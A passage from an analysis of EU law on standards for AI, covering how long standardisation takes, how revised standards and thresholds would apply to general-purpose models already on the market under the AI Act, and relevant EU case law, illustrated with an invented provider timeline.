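None of this is law yet. The proposal is before Parliament and the Council, which can amend it and must agree on a text. In December 2026 the three small-business associations were still asking for changes in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (Small Business Standards, 2026). The legislators took almost seventeen months to adopt the present regulation after the Commission proposed it in June 2011. At the same pace, they would adopt the new one in about March 2028.

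### Would four years be fast enough?

Taking four years to publish a standard would be fast enough for process duties, which can last a decade, but too slow for test methods, which usually last a few years. If a committee settles on its test methods at the start, they are already four years old when companies first use them. If it then starts on the next edition at once and takes another four years, they are eight years old when the replacement arrives. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after fourteen months, less than a third of the time the committee would need to publish one edition.

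If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 4,000-fold in four years. The trend may well slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for a four-year cycle to keep up.

The Commission's figure is an average for all kinds of products, from batteries to building materials, so it is not a forecast for AI. JTC 21 and the Commission took less time than that, 41 months, for EN 18286, which both considered late. The estimate therefore gives no reason to expect AI standards to be produced faster than they are today.

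Technical Specifications come closer to what test methods need. If one took 18 months to develop and three more to be cited, its method would be 21 months old when companies could first rely on it. If the committee began each new version as soon as the last one was cited, the method would be 42 months old when it was replaced. That is tolerable for a way of testing hacking ability but much too long for a fixed set of tasks, so the maintainers of a catalogue would still have to renew the tasks.

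JTC 21 could start work on a Technical Specification for frontier testing without waiting for the new regulation. If the Commission sent a request early in 2027, the committee could finish the specification in the second half of 2028, a few months after legislators might adopt the regulation. Companies could try out the draft long before then, while the Code still gave them a way to show compliance.

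## What happens to a model already on the market when the rules change?

When a new test method takes legal effect, companies will already have models on the market that they tested with an older one. Under EU product law, the rules that apply to each product depend on the date its manufacturer puts it on the market. This works well for products like boots and kettles, but a frontier model keeps changing after its release, and so do the risks its provider has to manage.

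### How product law replaces an edition

When the Commission cites a revised standard, it normally also sets a date for withdrawing the reference to the old edition. During the coexistence period before that date, manufacturers who follow either edition get the presumption of conformity.

Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/941 of 2 May 2023 cited the 2022 edition of the safety footwear standard EN ISO 20345 and gave manufacturers eighteen months before it withdrew the 2011 edition.

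| Manufacturer places the boots on the market | Edition that gives a presumption |
|---|---|
| Until 10 May 2023 | 2011 |
| 11 May 2023 to 10 November 2024 | Either |
| From 11 November 2024 | 2022 |

The day the manufacturer first supplies each pair determines which rules apply to it. A shop that bought boots in October 2024 could still sell them the following spring.

Companies should use the Official Journal to find the date when an old standard stops giving a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Summary list of harmonised standards* (2022), which covers electrical equipment, has a separate column for the day each reference is withdrawn and the presumption ends. National standards bodies follow a different timetable. The 2012 regulation requires them to withdraw conflicting national standards "within a reasonable deadline" after a new harmonised standard is published,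 so a body may stop selling an old edition that still gives a presumption.

The old method remains legal after withdrawal. A bootmaker may keep using the 2011 tests if it can show that its boots comply with the law. A provider of general-purpose models may likewise keep its old tests if it convinces the Commission that they are an adequate alternative. This should be easy if the new edition only tidied up the text, but it will be very hard if the Commission withdrew the old edition because dangerous models were passing its tests.

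### Why one date does not suit a model

The AI Act takes the concept of "placing on the market" from product law, where it is central. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an online copy of the law, defines this as first making a system or model available on the EU market, which happens only once for each model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, everything the original provider later builds on the same large pre-training run belongs to the same model, including fine-tuning after release. A provider could therefore update a model twenty times in two years without changing the date it was placed on the market.

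Under EU product law, an updated product can count as new and therefore have to meet the current rules. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* notes that the European Commission's handbook for these laws, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), contains a three-point test for software changes. Roughly, an updated product counts as new if the update changes its function or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, the risk has changed or grown, and a company supplies the updated product. The AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, so an original provider's update to a model does not make the model count as new.

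Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP, which few companies would use for fine-tuning. The new provider's duties would cover only the modification.

It is more sensible to judge a provider's work by the edition of the standard cited when the work was done, or should have been done, than by the edition cited when the model was released. An evaluation from February 2028 would be judged by the edition cited that month, and one from August 2030 by the edition cited then. The Act does not spell this out, but it is hard to see how else a presumption of conformity could apply to a continuing duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* points out that providers of models with systemic risk must assess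 risks and ensure cybersecurity along the entire lifecycle, which starts with the first large pre-training run. If the release date decided everything, a provider could keep using the tests of 2028 for as long as it built on the same pre-training run.

This makes record-keeping more important for models than for boots. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that switches to a revised standard must update the declaration of conformity for products it makes from then on, according to White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*. Providers of general-purpose models issue no such declaration, but their technical documentation could record the date of every test and the edition of the standard it followed.

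### What the AI Act says about older models

The Act has transitional rules of its own for products that were on the market before its duties applied. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the text as amended in 2026. The main rules are these:

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
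| High-risk AI systems | The day the high-risk rules start to apply: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Comply only if the design changes significantly afterwards; systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

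The rules in the first two rows treat old products very differently. A company that sells recruitment software can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it leaves the design unchanged, unless it sells to public authorities. According to a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments, the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type, which is more generous than the rule for boots. A model provider has two years to comply, even if it has not changed the model since 2024.

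The stricter rule for models makes sense because an old model can be as dangerous on 2 August 2027 as it was the day before, and it may have millions of users by then. The rule also suits a product that has no stable design. But Article 111 covers only the start of the Act. If a standard, a catalogue or the compute threshold changes in 2029, the article gives no transition to a model released in 2028, so any transition has to come from the measure that makes the change.

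A provider that mistakes the date a rule takes effect can face a large fine. Article 101 of the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company has some protection if it misread an unclear transition in good faith and can document why.

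### Retroactive rules and legitimate expectations

Where a measure contains no transition, companies can fall back on two general principles of EU law.

The principle of non-retroactivity prevents a measure from taking effect before its publication. The leading case is *Racke* (1979), in which a German importer of Yugoslav wine contested an import charge. The Court of Justice held that authorities may not apply a measure to people before those people could learn about it. The Court allowed exceptions if the measure's purpose requires them and the authorities respect legitimate expectations. The importer lost because the charge offset currency movements and could work only if it applied from the day those movements happened. The rule is stricter for penalties, as Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time.

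This protects providers less than it may seem, because a new rule can apply to an old situation without being retroactive. In *Westzucker* (1973), the Court held that amended rules normally apply to the future effects of situations that arose under the old ones. If a model has been on sale since 2028 and a new duty to test takes effect in 2030, the Commission can't fine the provider for not having tested in 2029, but it can require the provider to test from 2030 onwards.

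A company may then argue that it had a legitimate expectation that the old rule would continue. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted a premium from the European Community, the EU's predecessor, for delivering no milk for five years. During that time, the Community introduced milk quotas based on deliveries in a year when he had made none, so he got no quota. The Court declared the quota rules invalid insofar as they denied a quota to farmers in his position. It accepted that farmers who stop producing must expect the market rules to change, but the Community had encouraged this farmer to stop and then penalised him for stopping.

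Few AI companies will be able to claim legal protection from a rule change. The courts have repeatedly refused to protect traders who simply hoped that a rule would stay the same when the institutions had the power to change it. A company needs something more specific, such as a precise assurance from the Commission. "We will accept evaluations under the 2027 edition until 1 March 2030" would probably be enough, but a general statement that the Commission values predictability would not.

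### One model and three changes to its tests

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it on 1 March 2028. The threshold is still 10^25, so the model is in the systemic-risk category. The company tests it every February and August, starting in February 2028. The dates are invented, and the example assumes that a cited standard exists by early 2028, which is optimistic given JTC 21's record. Five changes follow.

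| Change | Takes effect | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission cites an amended standard | 1 September 2028 | It withdraws the old reference from 1 March 2030 |
| The maintainers of a catalogue replace version 3.2 with 3.3 | 10 October 2028 | None |
| A new test for cyber attacks opens in a living annex | 1 January 2029 | The old test closes to new assessments after 31 March 2029 |
| A delegated act raises the threshold to 10^26 | 1 July 2029 | None |
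| A delegated act lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 | 1 July 2030 | None |

The first four are easier to follow one at a time, as if the others had not happened.

Until 31 August 2028, only the old edition of the standard gives the company a presumption. From 1 September 2028 to 28 February 2030, either edition does, so the company can use the old one for its tests in February 2029, August 2029 and February 2030. For the August 2030 test, it has to follow the amended edition or defend its method without the presumption.

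The old results keep some value after withdrawal. If the AI Office asks in 2031 whether the company evaluated the model properly before release, the company can point to the edition cited in February 2028, but it cannot use that edition to show that the evaluation is adequate in 2031.

If the February 2030 test starts on 15 February and runs for three weeks, it will end after the old reference has been withdrawn. Product law has no rule for a test that spans the change, because a product such as a pair of boots cannot be partly on the market. The company should finish the test by 28 February or use the amended edition from the start.

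The standard contains an undated reference to the catalogue, which means version 3.2 until 9 October 2028 and version 3.3 from 10 October. The August 2028 test was correct when the company ran it, but the February 2029 test must use version 3.3.

If the company had postponed its August test and was running it on 10 October, it would lose the presumption for that test overnight. It could hardly claim a legitimate expectation, because anyone can tell from the words "current version" that the tests will change, and the catalogue's maintainers cannot give assurances on behalf of the EU. Its best option is to keep a dated copy of both versions and show that the differences do not matter for its model.

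The AI Office could help by announcing that it will accept results from the previous version for three months. Such a promise would be more useful here than in ordinary product law, where each member state has its own authorities. Only the European Commission enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models, so no other regulator could take a different view. The Commission has made a similar promise before. It says that in the first year after August 2025, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented all of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith.

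Suppose the living annex has the registration rule described earlier, with three months to finish a registered assessment. The company can use either the old or the new cyber test in February 2029. If it registers for the old test on 31 March, the last day allowed, it has until 30 June to finish. In August 2029, it must use the new test.

This protects the company while it is testing, but the rule doesn't set an expiry date for the results. A provider that registered no further assessment could keep its model on sale for years based on its old cyber test results. The AI Office could instead require providers to run each new test on every model on the market the day the test opens, but they would then have to retest every model twice a year. A reasonable compromise would be to let results count for twelve months, or until an update makes the model considerably more capable. The February 2029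 results would then last until February 2030.

During any transition, the company can choose between the old and new tests, but it must still mitigate the risks it knows about. If it tries the new test early and discovers that its model can find unknown flaws in hospital software, it has to reduce that risk at once.

### The same model and two changes to the threshold

If the threshold rises to 10^26 on 1 July 2029, the company's model falls below it that day. On 30 June the company still has all the duties for models with systemic risk. From 1 July it normally keeps only its Article 53 duties and can stop the tests it runs for Article 55. It must still report a serious incident that happened on 25 June, even if it only finishes the report in July, but it normally need not report one that happens on 5 July.

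The company should still get confirmation. The AI Act has no procedure for models that leave the systemic-risk category because the threshold moved, and the Commission could still consider this one capable enough to belong there. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 52*). Stopping the tests carries some legal risk until the Commission removes the company's model from that list.

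The higher threshold probably doesn't excuse past failures, though the courts would have to decide. If the company skipped its August 2028 test, it might argue that Article 49 of the Charter entitles it to benefit from a later, milder law. The Commission could reply that it raised the threshold because other models had grown, and that skipping the test was no more acceptable in 2028 than before.

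Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not affect this model, which was already in the category, but it would affect a smaller one, such as a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the reduction instead comes a year after an increase to 10^26, the company's model re-enters the category on 1 July 2030.

The Commission might not have the power to change the threshold by then. Parliament and the Council delegated that power for five years from 1 August 2024. The European Union's amended rules extend the delegation automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. They can also revoke it at any time, but acts already in force stay valid. If they ended the delegation in 2029, the threshold would remain at 10^26 until legislators changed the Act itself.

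This example assumes that they don't, and that the Official Journal publishes the new act on 10 June 2030. The two weeks for notifying the Commission start when the model meets the condition for the category, or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The drafters probably had in mind a model that passes a fixed threshold during training, rather than a change in the threshold that brings in a finished model. Counting from 1 July gives the company until 15 July. Counting from publication, when it could first know for certain that its model would meet the condition, gives it until 24 June, so it should notify by then.

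The company may argue in its notification that a model from early 2028 is no longer as capable as the most advanced models. That could well be true, but the company would still have to comply with Article 55 while the Commission decided.

From 1 July 2030 the company also needs a current evaluation. It stopped testing when the threshold went up, so its latest results date from February 2029. If the standard has changed as in the first example, the old edition lost its citation in March 2030, and the company has to set up the amended tests from scratch. Three weeks between publication and legal effect would be far too short for that work. The company would have known about the draft for months, but Parliament or Council could still have blocked the draft.

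The general principles would help the company only a little. Under *Racke* and the Charter, the Commission could not fine it for the year in which it had no duty to test, but under *Westzucker* the Commission could require tests from 1 July. To rely on *Mulder*, the company would need evidence that the Commission had encouraged it to count on the higher threshold, for instance by promising that models already on the market would remain exempt. Without such evidence, the company would mainly have to show that it was not negligent, by starting its tests on the day of publication and telling the AI Office when it expected to finish.

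A provider that had released the same model under a free and open-source licence would have more to do. It could have dropped its technical documentation in July 2029, because open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to keep it. A year later it would have to produce documentation covering the training and testing of a model from 2028, perhaps after the engineers who built it had left. It also could not recall copies that users had downloaded.

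The Commission could avoid most of these problems by writing a later start date for existing models into the delegated act. Six months would be enough to set up and run one round of tests, and the Commission could still designate a particularly dangerous model in the meantime.
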